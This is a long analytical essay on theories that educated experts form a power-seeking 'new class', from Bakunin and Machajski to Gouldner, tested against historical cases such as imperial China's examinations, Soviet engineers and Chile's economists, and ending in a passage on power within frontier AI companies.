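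Bakunin predicted in *Statism and Anarchy* that Marxists would create a new ruling group despite their best intentions. *Review of Bakunin's Statism and Anarchy* prefers this argument to his claim in the same book that Marx's favourite dream was a political dictatorship, and calls that claim unwarranted.

Many workers shared Bakunin's suspicion. At the first congress of the International Workingmen's Association in 1866, the French engraver Henri Tolain proposed admitting only manual workers as delegates, arguing that a diploma was a privilege just as capital was. His motion lost by 25 votes to 20. Marx had opposed it, and in 1872 his supporters expelled Bakunin from the association. Bakunin was also an intellectual competing to lead a workers' movement, so by his own theory, workers had reason to distrust him too.

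### Chomsky's two paths

In *Bakunin's Predictions*, the linguist and political writer Noam Chomsky (2017) credits Bakunin with a broader prediction, that intellectuals would take one of two paths. Some would use the workers' struggle to seize the state and become a "red bureaucracy". Others would see that this was hopeless and work as managers or propagandists for the people who already had economic power. Chomsky thinks this explains why intellectuals have so easily switched from defending Stalin to defending the American government. In his account, they changed their minds about who would win but still believed that clever people should rule.

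The first path is in Bakunin's book, but the second is much harder to find there. Bakunin did accuse state socialists of making "continuous deals" with governments and middle-class parties, but he meant revolutionaries who compromised on their way to power, not people who had given up on revolution and gone to work for its enemies. He also described a third path, which Chomsky leaves out. A few educated people, especially in Italy and Russia, had renounced their own class, and Bakunin thought they could do the workers "priceless services" if they overcame their vanity. Much of the two-path prediction is therefore Chomsky's own. Leaving out the third path also makes the prediction harder to test, because almost anything an intellectual does could count as either seeking power or serving it.

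### Education as inherited property

The Polish revolutionary Jan Wacław Machajski turned Bakunin's suspicion into an economic theory. While exiled in Siberia, he tried to work out why the German socialist party had become moderate. He first thought its leaders had made a mistake that he could persuade them to correct. By the end of his first essay, he had decided that they were acting in their own interest, because socialism served educated employees, whom he called "intellectual workers".

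*The "New Class"*, a chapter by Machajski's biographer Marshall Shatz, explains his theory. In his account, workers produce more than they receive in wages. Capitalists keep part of the difference and pay another part to managers, engineers, officials and professionals as high salaries. These people use the money to educate their children, who then qualify for the same kinds of jobs. Education is therefore a form of property that a family can pass on, like land. Machajski thought the main conflict in society was between people who did manual work and people who didn't, and he put everyone with a diploma in the second group.

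He predicted that socialist parties would use the workers to win power for the educated. Flewers's *Socialism and the Intelligentsia* describes two versions of the prediction. In western Europe, intellectuals would replace the capitalists as the ruling class. In Russia, where socialists said the country was not ready for socialism, the workers would be "cannon-fodder" in a revolution that gave the educated a comfortable place under capitalism.

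Machajski had taken the idea of a growing educated middle class from the German Marxist Karl Kautsky, who drew the opposite conclusion. Kautsky argued that an actor and a clergyman, or a chemist and an editorial writer, had no common interest, only those of their separate professions. He thought many of them could become allies of the workers, because they didn't profit directly from exploitation and their education helped them see beyond their own concerns. Machajski replied that they all wanted to keep their monopoly of education. This is plausible for doctors, who earn more if fewer people can become doctors. But teachers find more work when more people go to school, so not every educated person gains from keeping education scarce.

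A second weakness is Machajski's assumption that only manual work creates value. If an engineer designs a machine that doubles a factory's output, at least part of her higher salary comes from what she added. This objection doesn't undermine his point about inheritance, which requires only that well-paid parents can buy an education that others can't afford.

Machajski had little to say about what workers should do instead. Flewers reports the criticism that he distrusted even workers who became educated, because he thought learning would help them deceive the rest. This left him relying on secret conspiracies, whose leaders are harder to hold to account than party officials. Chernovskaya (2022), in *Criticism of Marxism as a Proto-theory of Cultural Capital*, argues that his theory nevertheless directly influenced Western theories of the new class later in the century.

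### Why officials and leaders are hard to control

Bakunin and Machajski focused mainly on what people learn at universities. Max Weber, writing in Germany in the 1910s, noticed that officials also have knowledge they can get only by doing their jobs. A tax official has studied law, like many other people, but he also knows what is in the files. A minister who arrives from outside is an amateur facing professionals. Weber's example was Frederick the Great of Prussia, whose orders to abolish serfdom came to nothing because his officials ignored them as an amateur's passing ideas.

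Training takes years and anyone with the right education can get it, but officials can make the knowledge in their files scarce simply by refusing to share it. Weber called official secrecy bureaucracy's own invention. Diplomats and generals have good reasons to hide some things from enemies, but he thought that officials kept far more secret than this justified, and that they resisted any attempt by a parliament to investigate for itself because a badly informed parliament could not challenge them. He therefore wanted parliament to have strong powers of inquiry. He also predicted that socialism would make the problem worse. Private companies and the state could check each other, but if the state took over the companies, officials would run everything.

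Weber also made an important objection to theories of this kind. He argued that a group that society can't do without isn't necessarily powerful, though many people assume it is. Slave economies depend on slaves, who have no power. Officials are indispensable too, but they may either give the orders or carry out someone else's. Weber singled out capitalist entrepreneurs as people who could usually match the experts, because they knew their own businesses as well as the experts did.

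His younger colleague Robert Michels asked why even parties that believed in equality had powerful leaders. In *Political Parties* (1911) he concentrated on the German Social Democrats, to whom he had belonged. Hundreds of thousands of members can't all discuss things together, so a party that size needs delegates and paid officials. The officials become good at speeches, negotiations and budgets. They also run the party newspaper and set the agenda. Most members are busy or not very interested, and many are grateful that someone else does the work. A metalworker who has spent ten years as a party official doesn't want to go back to the factory, so he comes to care more about the organisation's survival than about its original aims.

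Michels predicted that every large organisation would come to be run by a small group that looks after itself first, and he called this the iron law of oligarchy. Gouldner remarks that it answers Marx's question about whether a whole trade union sits on its executive committee. It doesn't, and the committee becomes the ruling group. Its members don't need a university degree, because they acquire the relevant skills by holding office.

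Michels's term "iron law" is an exaggeration. *Union Democracy* (1956), by the sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset and two colleagues, describes an American printers' union in which two organised parties regularly voted each other out of office. Members were well informed about the union, and defeated leaders could return to a well-paid trade. The union was unusual, but it shows that whether leaders become entrenched depends on conditions that an organisation can sometimes change. Michels also paid little attention to the difference between leaders whom nobody can remove and leaders who have to win elections. Both are a minority, but leaders who face elections have to worry about what members think.

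### Managers and specialists inside the company

Weber thought that an owner could stand up to his experts. James Burnham, an American philosopher who had recently left the Trotskyist movement, argued in *The Managerial Revolution* (1941) that owners were losing this ability. The shareholders of a large company no longer ran it, and many had never seen its factories. Power was passing to production managers, engineers and the heads of government agencies. Burnham thought real ownership meant controlling who could use the factories and who got the best share of what they produced. He expected the managers who had this control to become the ruling class in law as well, mostly by having the state take over industry and then running the state. He saw Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union and, in a milder form, Roosevelt's New Deal as stages of the same change.

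Burnham predicted that Germany would win the Second World War, that it would not attack the Soviet Union until it had defeated Britain, and that the Soviet Union would then break apart. Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, while Britain was still fighting, and lost the war in 1945.

George Orwell reviewed James Burnham's predictions in a 1946 essay, *Second Thoughts on James Burnham*. He noticed that Burnham kept making the mistake of predicting that whatever was happening would continue. When Germany was winning, Burnham expected a German victory, and when the Soviet Union was winning, he expected it to dominate Europe and Asia. Orwell attributed this to Burnham's admiration for power, which made whoever was strongest look unbeatable. He also thought Burnham had never asked why people want power, but had treated the desire for it as a fixed part of human nature, like hunger.

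Orwell admitted that the general theory of who runs factories was very plausible, and failed forecasts about a war don't refute it. He agreed that society was moving towards rule by a few. He also observed that Britain's warmest admirers of the Soviet system were mostly scientists, teachers, journalists and officials, not industrial managers. He suspected that they were attracted by the prospect of a society run by people like themselves.

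In *The New Industrial State* (1967), the economist John Kenneth Galbraith extended the argument to specialists below top management. He compared Ford's first car, which the company sold within months of its founding in 1903, with the Mustang, which took three and a half years and about $59 million for design and tooling in the 1960s. A project like the Mustang depends on metallurgists, designers, market researchers and many other specialists, and no single person understands all their work. The company's president can't easily overrule a recommendation that dozens of people have shaped, because he doesn't know what they know.

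Galbraith called everyone who contributes to these decisions the technostructure, a much broader group than Burnham's managers. Battistini's *The New Class of Neoconservatism and the De/legitimization of American Capitalism* describes it as a collective body reaching from the board of directors to technicians and analysts. Galbraith predicted that such companies would make enough profit to keep shareholders quiet and would then pursue growth, which creates jobs and promotions for the specialists. He also expected the companies to become harder to distinguish from the government departments they worked with. Battistini finds him undecided about the political result. Galbraith worried about individual liberty but expected the state to serve the needs of business more than the other way round.

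Weber's point about slaves applies here too. If a company's engineers are the only people who know whether a new engine will work, they can stop the board from making a bad one, but the board can still close the engine division and dismiss them. Specialists can control the details of a decision without controlling its purpose. Galbraith's theory also assumes that shareholders are passive, so it is weakest where one person owns most of a company or where an outsider can buy it and replace the management.

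### A ruling class without private property

Communist governments had abolished most private ownership, which according to Marx should have left no basis for a ruling class. Milovan Djilas, a leader of communist Yugoslavia before he turned against the system, argued in *The New Class* (1957) that communist rulers collectively owned the economy. The law gave the factories to the nation, but party officials decided how to use them, who would work in them and who would enjoy the income. The officials' positions also gave them villas, cars and access to special shops. In Djilas's account, this class didn't exist before the revolution. It grew out of the party that made the revolution, and people entered it by joining the party.

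Zacharias (2017), in *Intelligentsia and a new class*, compares Djilas's new class with Machajski's intelligentsia because both look after only their own interests. But the groups differ, since a doctor with no political connections belongs only to Machajski's ruling class and a poorly educated party secretary only to Djilas's. Djilas expected party officials to give up none of their control willingly, because any independent organisation would threaten it.

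The main objection to calling party officials a class is that they did not own their positions. Leon Trotsky had already argued in 1936 that Soviet officials were not a class because they had no shares or bonds and could not leave their positions to their children. An official who lost favour also lost his villa and, under Stalin, possibly his life. Djilas could answer that the group kept its control even as its members changed. That is a good reason to say that party officials ruled, but whether they were a class depends on how important inheritance is to the definition of a class.

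The Hungarian writer György Konrád and the sociologist Iván Szelényi thought that Djilas had defined the ruling class too narrowly. They wrote *The Intellectuals on the Road to Class Power* secretly in the early 1970s, and the police arrested them in 1974. They argued that in a market economy, owners of capital decide how to use the wealth left over after a society has met its basic needs, whereas in a planned economy, the state collects that wealth and planners decide whether to spend it on a steelworks or new flats. The planners justify this power by claiming to know what society really needs. Intellectuals of all kinds can make that claim, so Konrád and Szelényi concluded that the whole educated group, including economists, engineers and writers, was becoming the ruling class.

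They had found some evidence for this in their research on housing. The state let its new, heavily subsidised flats mostly to better-educated and better-paid families, while many workers had to build or buy homes with their own money. Planners defended the policy as fair to everybody, though it favoured people like themselves.

Konrád and Szelényi also reinterpreted the Russian revolution. In Flewers's summary, they saw the Bolshevik party as the organisation that intellectuals needed to seize power. Vladimir Lenin wanted to remove all distinctions between workers and intellectuals in the party, which seems to count against this view. They replied that a worker who became a full-time revolutionary joined the intelligentsia. That may have been true of many individuals, but the argument makes the theory very hard to disprove, because any worker who gains power stops counting as a worker.

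Konrád and Szelényi predicted that party officials would gradually have to share power with the rest of the educated, whose skills they needed. Szelényi later concluded that this had not happened, because the officials refused to share power and a new group of small private businesses grew up instead. *Normative Frames and Systemic Imperatives* (Kennedy and Szelényi, 2020) discusses how his views on intellectuals and class have changed.

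### Gouldner's flawed universal class

Gouldner applied the idea to both East and West. In *The Future of Intellectuals and the Rise of the New Class* (1979), he described a class of technical experts and humanistic intellectuals who live off cultural capital, meaning education and skills that bring in an income as money capital does. They also share what he called the culture of critical discourse, a way of arguing in which claims must rest on reasons rather than the speaker's rank. This makes them challenge the authority of owners, priests and party secretaries, but they also look down on people who can't argue this way.

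According to *The future of the intellectuals* (2016), Gouldner thought that capitalists deeply resented this class but depended on it for new technology and efficient management. He expected that dependence to make the class more powerful. He also expected it to become radical where educated people outnumbered suitable jobs, or where the old rulers blocked its members from promotion.

Marx saw the workers as a universal class, whose interests were those of humanity. Gouldner called the new class a *flawed* universal class because it favours free discussion, which benefits everyone, but also wants higher pay and more control for itself. He still thought it was the best hope available. His judgement is less gloomy than Bakunin's or Machajski's, and it can explain why professions that defend free speech also restrict who may join them.

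The main objection is again Kautsky's. An engineer at an oil company and a professor of literature may argue in a similar style, but they vote differently and want different things from the government. Gouldner knew there was tension between the two halves of the class he described, but he thought their common way of speaking would hold them together. But a shared style of argument is weak evidence that people will act together, especially when that style encourages them to disagree.

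In the United States, conservatives took over the idea of the new class and used it against the educated. The writer David Bazelon had argued in 1964 that "education-capital" was replacing money as the way to win control of the state, and he wanted the educated to lead a coalition with the poor. Irving Kristol instead accused teachers, journalists and officials of secretly planning to replace capitalism, using pollution and public safety as excuses for more regulation. The German sociologist Helmut Schelsky wrote of a new priesthood that would rule by controlling education and the media.

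Battistini finds that the term grew more popular as it became less precise, until it could cover anybody with a college degree. *Alienated Elites* cites the historian Christopher Lasch, who observed that the term let conservatives attack elites without attacking big business. Kristol and Schelsky were themselves intellectuals who wanted influence over government. A theory that explains everyone's political views by their interests must explain its author's views that way too, so readers still have to look at the evidence for it.

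### Four conditions

The theories name different groups, but between them they rely on four conditions:

1. **Scarce knowledge.** A few people know something that others need and can't easily learn.
2. **Control by its holders.** The people who have the knowledge decide what to use it for.
3. **A shared interest.** They gain from the same things and can act together to get them.
4. **A claim to serve everyone.** They present their own power as good for society as a whole.

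Scarce skills and a shared interest aren't enough to explain why experts seek power. Dentists have both, since their skills are rare and they can all charge more if a licensing board limits the number of new dentists. But they don't claim that everyone would be better off if dentists ran the country, and nobody would obey them if they made that claim.

Knowledge can be scarce for natural or artificial reasons. Bakunin's sociologists were rare because their subject was difficult, and wider education would produce more of them. Weber's officials had scarce knowledge because they kept it secret, which wider education would not change. The party officials whom Djilas described hardly needed scarce knowledge. They needed control of the factories and the police, and their claim to understand history better than anyone else mainly served to justify that control. His theory therefore fits the first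 condition badly, although it is one of the best-known theories of the new class.

Control is the condition that theorists most often assume without proving. An expert who can refuse to work, and whom nobody can replace, may be able to dictate terms. If her employer can hire someone else or order her to write down what she knows, the employer has the power, even if she is well paid. Owners, elected politicians or generals may therefore use expert knowledge to rule without being experts themselves.

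A small group is more likely to share an interest than a large one. The 20 members of a party executive may all lose their salaries if the party collapses, and they can meet in one room to prevent it. Several million graduates can't meet like that, and many of them would gain from one another's losses. So Michels, who wrote about small ruling groups, has less to explain than Machajski or Gouldner.

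Claiming to serve everyone helps a group win supporters and makes its opponents look ignorant or selfish. The claim is often sincere. But it also gives other people a standard to judge the group by, as Djilas did when he compared the villas of Yugoslavia's leaders with the classless society they had promised.

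## What happened when experts sought or held power?

Theorists of a new class tend to assume that experts control what happens to their knowledge. Historians have studied several groups of experts closely enough to test this assumption by asking what the experts knew, who gave them authority and whether they could keep that authority.

### China's imperial examinations

Chinese emperors chose officials by written examination for about 1,300 years, until 1905. Candidates studied the Confucian classics, moral philosophy and statecraft, not technical subjects, and in later centuries had to write highly formal essays. Elman (2014) estimates in *Late Traditional Chinese Civilization in Motion, 1400–1900* that about 1.5 million men took the local examinations around 1500. About 75,000 went on to the provincial round and 6,000 to the final one in the capital.

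China's emperor made the final decision on who passed the civil service examinations. In 1397, all 51 successful candidates came from the south. The emperor, who had founded the Ming dynasty, was furious. He had several senior officials executed and chose another 61 men himself, all from the north.

Examinations also made officials easier to replace. Great families had previously controlled most appointments, and a noble official who quarrelled with the emperor could fall back on land, relatives and sometimes soldiers. An examination graduate had only his office, and thousands of men with the same training wanted it. *Noble No More* (Chen, Fan and Huang, 2023) tests whether this put officials in more danger, using the careers of 5,353 officials between 265 and 1644. It compares local administrators, whom the examinations affected most, with officials in the central ministries. The two groups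 faced similar risks before the examinations began, but afterwards the local administrators were 15.2% more likely to be purged, and they also died younger. The gap in purges remained even among those in which the emperor was directly involved.

This comparison assumes that nothing else made local posts more dangerous than ministry posts over the centuries, which is hard to establish. But other research also finds that the examinations strengthened the throne. *A Longevity Mechanism of Chinese Absolutism* (Huang and Yang, 2022) argues that the examinations helped Chinese rulers stay in power longer than European ones. *Elite Capture, Meritocracy and Social Stability* examines reforms between 960 and 1127 that hid candidates' names from the examiners and stopped local officials from recommending people. More commoners passed, and unrest fell in the places where powerful families had been strongest.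 According to Inference's *The Chinese Civil Examinations*, the court introduced its eleventh-century changes as part of a wider effort to control the army, the bureaucracy and local strongmen.

The scholars did have influence, since they helped write the curriculum, tutored the emperors and judged a dynasty by classical ideals that scholars had formulated. Elman describes a partnership between court and scholars in which the emperor was the stronger partner. The scholars' families also kept their advantage, because preparing a son for the examinations took years of private teaching. Peasants, artisans and traders made up about 90% of the population but were not among the highest graduates. Machajski's description of education as inherited property therefore fits imperial China quite well, but his prediction that the educated would become the ruling class fits badly, since they had many centuries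 to replace the emperor and never did.

### The American Technocrats

The Technocracy movement of 1932 and 1933 made a much larger demand with much less to support it. Its leader, Howard Scott, wanted engineers and other technical experts to run the United States. Time's *Science Technocrat*, written at the height of the craze, describes his headquarters at Columbia University, where some three dozen unemployed engineers, architects and draughtsmen were charting how much energy American industries used. The Technocrats said the charts would prove the price system unworkable. One of their examples was a machine that made 442 light bulbs a minute and, they claimed, replaced 10,000 men.

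They wanted to replace money with tokens representing units of energy. Everyone would work perhaps twelve and a half hours a week for 20 years and receive the same large income. But energy doesn't measure what people want. Two books may take the same energy to print even if nobody wants to read one of them, so somebody would still have to decide what to produce.

Scott had no party, union or army, and he never explained how the country would switch from dollars to energy tokens. His only asset was his reputation as an expert, which he lost when people examined his record. Earlier colleagues had wrongly believed that he held a German doctorate. American Heritage's *Howard Scott and His Technocratic Utopia* reports that government investigators accused him of "gross waste, inefficiency, and shoddy workmanship" in his wartime engineering work. Temple (1944), a hostile critic, recalls that Columbia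 hurried to deny any connection with him once he was in the headlines, and that many of his fellow researchers left.

The movement was effectively over by the end of 1933. Akin (1977), in *Technocracy and the American Dream*, attributes its collapse to its failure to reconcile rule by a technical elite with democracy. Scott's character and the scorn of professional economists must have contributed too. *Technocracy Movement* gives the Technocrats some credit for making Americans more willing to accept a bigger federal role in the economy. But Franklin Roosevelt, an elected president, created that role, and the engineers who built his dams worked for him.

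### Soviet engineers

After 1917 the Bolsheviks controlled Russia's factories but had few people who could run them. Fitzpatrick reports in *Stalin and the Making of a New Elite, 1928-1939* that fewer than 1% of Communists had completed higher education in 1927, and that only 138 Communist engineers worked in industrial enterprises in 1928. Most of the experts had trained under the tsar. Their Communist directors were often former workers with a few years of schooling, and in many plants the experts made the decisions while the director signed the papers and went to meetings. One man who had managed and part-owned large metal works before the revolution was effectively running the metal industry for the state.

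This was the situation Weber described, in which an amateur minister faces expert officials, and for a few years the officials prevailed. Stalin then used the police against the experts. In 1928 the state tried 53 engineers and managers from the Shakhty coal district for sabotage and shot five of them. In 1930 eight more experts confessed to leading an "Industrial Party" that was plotting with foreign powers to overthrow the government. Historians regard the plot as an invention. Engineers who criticised Stalin's giant projects were in particular danger. The Christian Science Monitor's *Stalin's Collision Course With 20th-Century Technology* gives the example of Peter Palchinsky, whom the secret police shot in 1929.

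Their usefulness had not protected the experts, but in June 1931 Stalin called off the campaign against them because industry could not manage without them. Leonid Ramzin, the chief defendant in the Industrial Party trial, designed a new boiler while a prisoner and later won a Stalin Prize for it.

Stalin's longer-term answer was to train experts who belonged to the party. About 150,000 workers and Communists entered higher education during the first five-year plan, many of them to study engineering. The purges of 1937 and 1938 then removed many of the older managers, and the new graduates took their jobs. Fitzpatrick describes an old director travelling to Moscow with the 32-year-old junior engineer who was about to replace him.

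Many Soviet leaders trained as engineers but governed as party officials. *Technology and Society under Lenin and Stalin* (Bailes, 1978) reports that more than three quarters of recent Politburo members had come from the technical intelligentsia. Leonid Brezhnev, for example, graduated from a metallurgical institute in 1935. Their training matched Bakunin's prediction of rule by "state engineers", but the party had selected these men for their class background and loyalty before it sent them to college. In 1937 a group of prominent industrial managers hurried to finish their engineering degrees and told the newspapers, but they were purged anyway. Engineers didn't act together as a class either, since the technical intelligentsia also produced the largest group of dissenters, including Andrei Sakharov and Alexander Solzhenitsyn.

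*Science as Co-Producer of Soviet Polity* (2020) argues that scientists, engineers and enthusiasts for science helped to shape the Soviet state, from its foundations in the 1920s to the reforms of the 1980s, rather than serving mainly as its tools. For example, about 200 engineers and scientists drafted the electrification plan that Lenin adopted in 1920. Experts can evidently influence a ruler's goals as well as his methods. This gave Soviet experts real power over others, but only while the ruler agreed.

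### The atomic scientists

The physicists who built the first atomic bomb had knowledge that was rare, secret and decisive in war. In June 1945 seven scientists at the Chicago branch of the bomb project, led by the Nobel laureate James Franck, wrote a report opposing a surprise nuclear attack on Japan. They argued that other countries would soon have the bomb, that such an attack would start an arms race, and that the United States should first show the weapon to the world's representatives in a desert or on a barren island.

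The government consulted four other physicists, including Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the Los Alamos laboratory. They replied that they could see no demonstration likely to end the war and no acceptable alternative to military use. They added that scientists had no special competence in the political and military problems the bomb raised. In July, 70 scientists signed a petition to President Truman, but it never reached him because the army controlled the channels it had to pass through.

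The scientists did better when they could speak in public. In the winter of 1945 they campaigned against a bill that would have given the armed forces a large part in running atomic energy, and Congress put civilian commissioners in charge instead. Alice Kimball Smith's history *A Peril and a Hope* (1965) recounts the campaign. The scientists' expertise got them a hearing, but they still had to persuade the legislators, who made the decision.

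Oppenheimer later chaired the new commission's scientific advisers. In October 1949 all eight advisers present at the decisive meeting opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, partly because nobody yet had a workable design and partly on moral grounds. Edward Teller and other eminent physicists lobbied for the bomb, and in January 1950 Truman ordered the work to go ahead. In 1954, after a hearing that examined Oppenheimer's past Communist associations and his advice on the hydrogen bomb, the commission voted 4–1 to revoke his security clearance, which ended his access to the secrets on which his influence depended. In 2022, 55 years after his death, the Department of Energy cancelled the decision because the process had been unfair.

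The US government needed physicists to build nuclear weapons, but it could replace any one of them. Physicists might have stopped the hydrogen bomb if they had all refused to work on it. But they disagreed about whether to build it, so Truman only had to side with those who advised him to go ahead.

### Economists under military rule in Chile

From 1956, an American-funded agreement between the University of Chicago and the Catholic University of Chile sent about a hundred Chilean students to Chicago to study economics. They came back believing in free trade, low inflation and small government. Juan Gabriel Valdés's *Pinochet's Economists* (1995) describes how little success they had at first. They offered a programme to the conservative candidate in the 1970 presidential election, but he didn't adopt it, and he lost.

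Chile's army overthrew the elected socialist president, Salvador Allende, in September 1973. A group of economists known as the "Chicago Boys" had a detailed plan ready, so thick that people called it "the Brick", and the generals had none. But General Augusto Pinochet gave the economists full control of economic policy only in 1975, when inflation was still above 300% a year. They cut public spending, sold state companies and reduced most tariffs to 10%. Output fell by about 13% in 1975, then grew quickly from 1977 to 1981. It fell by about 14% in 1982, after the finance minister, Sergio de Castro, had kept the peso fixed to the dollar for too long. Pinochet removed de Castro and devalued the currency two months later.

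The economists could ignore unions, Congress and voters because the army had banned strikes, closed Congress and killed or imprisoned opponents. But they had to take the army's own interests into account. The state kept the big copper mines, and a share of their sales went directly to the armed forces. When the government moved workers into private pensions in 1981, soldiers kept their old scheme.

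In 1989 Hernán Büchi, a later and more successful finance minister, ran for president as the regime's candidate and won about 29% of the vote. The elected governments that followed raised taxes and social spending but kept free trade and low inflation, so the economists' ideas outlasted their time in office. This doesn't prove that the public had been persuaded, because the regime had made some of these policies hard to reverse, for example by granting the central bank independence just before it left power.

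### What larger samples show

Duncan McDonnell and Marco Valbruzzi (2014) counted 24 governments led by technocrats, meaning prime ministers from outside party politics, between the end of the Second World War and June 2013 in the 27 countries that were in the European Union at the end of that period. Only a few of these governments also had more technocrats than party politicians in the cabinet and a mandate to change policy broadly. All 24 needed the support or tolerance of a parliament. Mario Monti, an economist who became Italy's prime minister during the debt crisis of 2011, governed for just over a year before a large party withdrew its support. The coalition he led in the 2013 election won about a tenth of the vote.

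Despina Alexiadou and Hakan Gunaydin (2019) studied about four decades of finance minister appointments in European democracies and found that governments were more likely to choose a technocrat during a severe economic crisis. They argue that prime ministers do this partly to reassure lenders, because a minister with no political career to protect can promise unpopular cuts more credibly. On this account, politicians want a technocrat's independence as much as the expertise, and they decide when to appoint one.

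The evidence on whether experts govern better is mixed. Axel Dreher and colleagues (2009) studied more than 500 heads of government in over 70 countries from 1970 to 2002. Former entrepreneurs and scientists were more likely to carry out market reforms, but leaders' education had no reliable effect. Timothy Besley and colleagues (2011), using data on more than 1,000 leaders since 1875, found that growth was higher under more educated leaders. They focused on changes of leader caused by natural death or illness, to separate a leader's effect from the circumstances that brought the leader to power. Nicholas Carnes and Noam Lupu (2016) used evidence from national leaders, close American elections and Brazilian mayors, and found that politicians with degrees did not preside over more prosperous countries and were no less likely to be corrupt. A degree is a crude measure of expertise, though,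 since a lawyer with a doctorate may know no more about banking than a trade unionist does.

### Do experts ever rule in their own right?

The cases and samples mostly suggest that experts gain office as servants of somebody else. An emperor, a party, an elected government or an army appointed them and could dismiss them. The Technocrats had no such patron and never gained office.

Iran after its 1979 revolution is the strongest counterexample. Its ruling jurists justified their power by their knowledge, and they served no general or party that could dismiss them. Ayatollah Ruhollah Khomeini had argued in 1970 that in the absence of a divinely guided leader, the people most learned in Islamic law should govern. The new constitution gave the highest office to a leading religious jurist, who commanded the armed forces and appointed the head of the judiciary. The Assembly of Experts chose this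 leader. A council, half of whose members were jurists, could veto laws and exclude candidates from elections.

Religious learning alone didn't bring Iran's clerics to power. Khomeini also led a mass movement, and the clerics had mosques and followers in every town. Learning also mattered less once they ruled. Khomeini's chosen successor, Hussein-Ali Montazeri, was one of the country's most senior scholars, but he lost his position in 1989 after criticising mass executions. The regime then dropped the requirement that the leader hold the highest clerical rank, and Ali Khamenei, a much less distinguished scholar, took over. Iran is good evidence that a learned group can seize a state and keep it, but also that such a group may then value loyalty more than learning when it chooses a leader.

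Portugal is a better example for readers who doubt that religious law is real expertise. In 1928 its military government, which was close to bankruptcy, asked the economics professor António de Oliveira Salazar to be finance minister. He accepted on condition that he could veto every ministry's spending. He balanced the budget, became prime minister in 1932 and ruled as a dictator until 1968. Unlike the Chicago economists in Chile, he became so useful to the army that he could take charge of the government it had set up. He kept power with censorship and a secret police, as dictators without his training did.

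### Arguing from famous cases

Famous cases are a biased sample, because a trial or a public humiliation makes a better story than a long, quiet career. Suppose 100 groups of experts gain power, and 60 keep it while 40 lose it. If half of the losers become famous but only a tenth of the others do, there will be 20 famous losers and 6 famous survivors. About 77% of the famous cases will end in defeat, compared with 40% of all cases. This bias makes it easy to overlook central bankers and drug regulators, who make binding decisions for decades without much drama.

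Five cases would be too few even in a random sample. If experts came to rule in their own right 30% of the time, five random cases would still include no example about 17% of the time (0.7⁵). Finding none would be surprising, with less than a 5% chance, only if the true share were above about 45%.

Any count of experts in power also depends on how rulers are classified. Brezhnev was a qualified engineer who ruled a superpower, but he counts as an expert only if he is classified by his training rather than his party career. Anyone who reclassifies each successful expert as a politician will never find an expert in power. Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz (2014) classified 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010, mainly as party, military, personal or royal rule. They had no category for rule by experts, so their data can't show how common it is.

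The larger samples are also biased, because governments call in technocrats when things are already going badly. A poor economy under a technocrat may therefore have led to the appointment rather than resulted from it. A fairer test would start with a list of posts, such as every finance minister and central bank governor in a group of countries, and record who held each post, who could dismiss them and whether anyone did.

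## Are AI companies an intellectual elite seeking power?

Theories of a new class describe educated people who have scarce knowledge, decide how to use it, share an interest and claim that their power serves everyone. Frontier AI companies seem to fit this description only partly. They compete fiercely for a small number of scientists and often promise to benefit all of humanity, but the researchers who know how to train a frontier model mostly don't decide what to do with it. Founders, executives and investors make those decisions, because they own shares or hold positions that let them give orders.

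### Four groups compared

| Group | Scarce knowledge | Control by its holders | Shared interest | Claim to serve everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research staff | Strong | Weak for one person, strong if nearly all act together | Strong within a company, weak between companies | Common |
| Founders and executives | Varies, since only some are scientists | Strong, but it comes from shares and office | Weak, because they are rivals | Strong |
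| Investors and compute suppliers | Strong for chipmakers, unnecessary for investors | Strong over money and chips | Weak, because investors back rival companies | Weak |
| Defence ministries | Military secrets, but not how to build the best models | Strong over what they buy, weak over training | Fairly strong | Limited to their own country |

Research staff learn much of what they know through practice, such as how to tell why a large training run is going wrong, and outsiders can't learn it from published papers. But their contracts limit what they can do with this knowledge. The Hill reports that 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, six of them anonymous, signed a letter complaining that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns to anyone outside the companies.

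Staff can sometimes make a company drop a project. In 2018 Google was working with the Pentagon on Project Maven, which developed AI for drones. *Tech workers as producers of technology in digital capitalism* (Gnisa, 2025) attributes Google's withdrawal to open letters and one team's refusal to do the work. The Pentagon continued with other contractors, so the engineers controlled Google's involvement but not what happened to the technology.

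Founders and executives make the boldest claims to serve everyone, but they don't all have the same knowledge. Dario Amodei was a researcher at OpenAI before he ran Anthropic, while Sam Altman invested in start-ups before he ran OpenAI, so leading a major AI company evidently doesn't require a scientific career. These leaders also compete for the same customers and staff, and Elon Musk spent two years suing Altman.

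Investors need money but don't need to know about AI. Chipmakers have rare technical knowledge, but they gain when several developers bid for their chips. Someone who has invested in a single developer would instead like it to beat the others. Neither group usually claims to act for humanity. Piedmont Exedra (2026) reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told the court in Musk's lawsuit that his company's responsibility was to its shareholders.

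Defence ministries know things about enemies and weapons that AI companies don't, but they buy their best models from those companies. In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon relied on its legal power to exclude a supplier and didn't claim to understand AI better. Pentagon officials are more like the officials in Weber's theory, whose power comes from their posts and secrets, than like a class of scientists.

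### How knowledge becomes property

According to Gnisa's review, Marxist theories of technical workers hold that control of production depends on money to invest, command over other people's work, and the development of technology. Factory owners have the money but don't necessarily know how to run the factory, so engineers who do can win higher pay and more freedom than other employees.

An AI company can keep more of its experts' knowledge than most employers can. A surgeon who leaves a hospital takes her skill with her. So does a researcher who leaves an AI company, but the company keeps the code he wrote and the weights of every model he helped train, and it can go on selling those models without him.

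A contract can also give a company knowledge it didn't discover. Microsoft invested $13 billion in OpenAI between 2019 and 2023 and received OpenAI's know-how and an exclusive licence to sell products based on its technology, although OpenAI could sell them too. Microsoft could also place 20 of its employees inside OpenAI. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that access to the technology was central to his willingness to invest.

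Researchers who leave a company keep the ability to make the next model, which is worth more when models go out of date quickly. Suppose a company earns $10 billion a year as long as it keeps replacing its models. If its whole research staff left and revenue then halved every year, it would earn about $19 billion over five years instead of $50 billion, a loss to the owners of $31 billion. If revenue fell by only 10% a year, they would lose about $9 billion. So fast progress strengthens researchers as a group, and a slowdown would strengthen whoever owns the existing models.

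### Who had power at OpenAI in November 2023?

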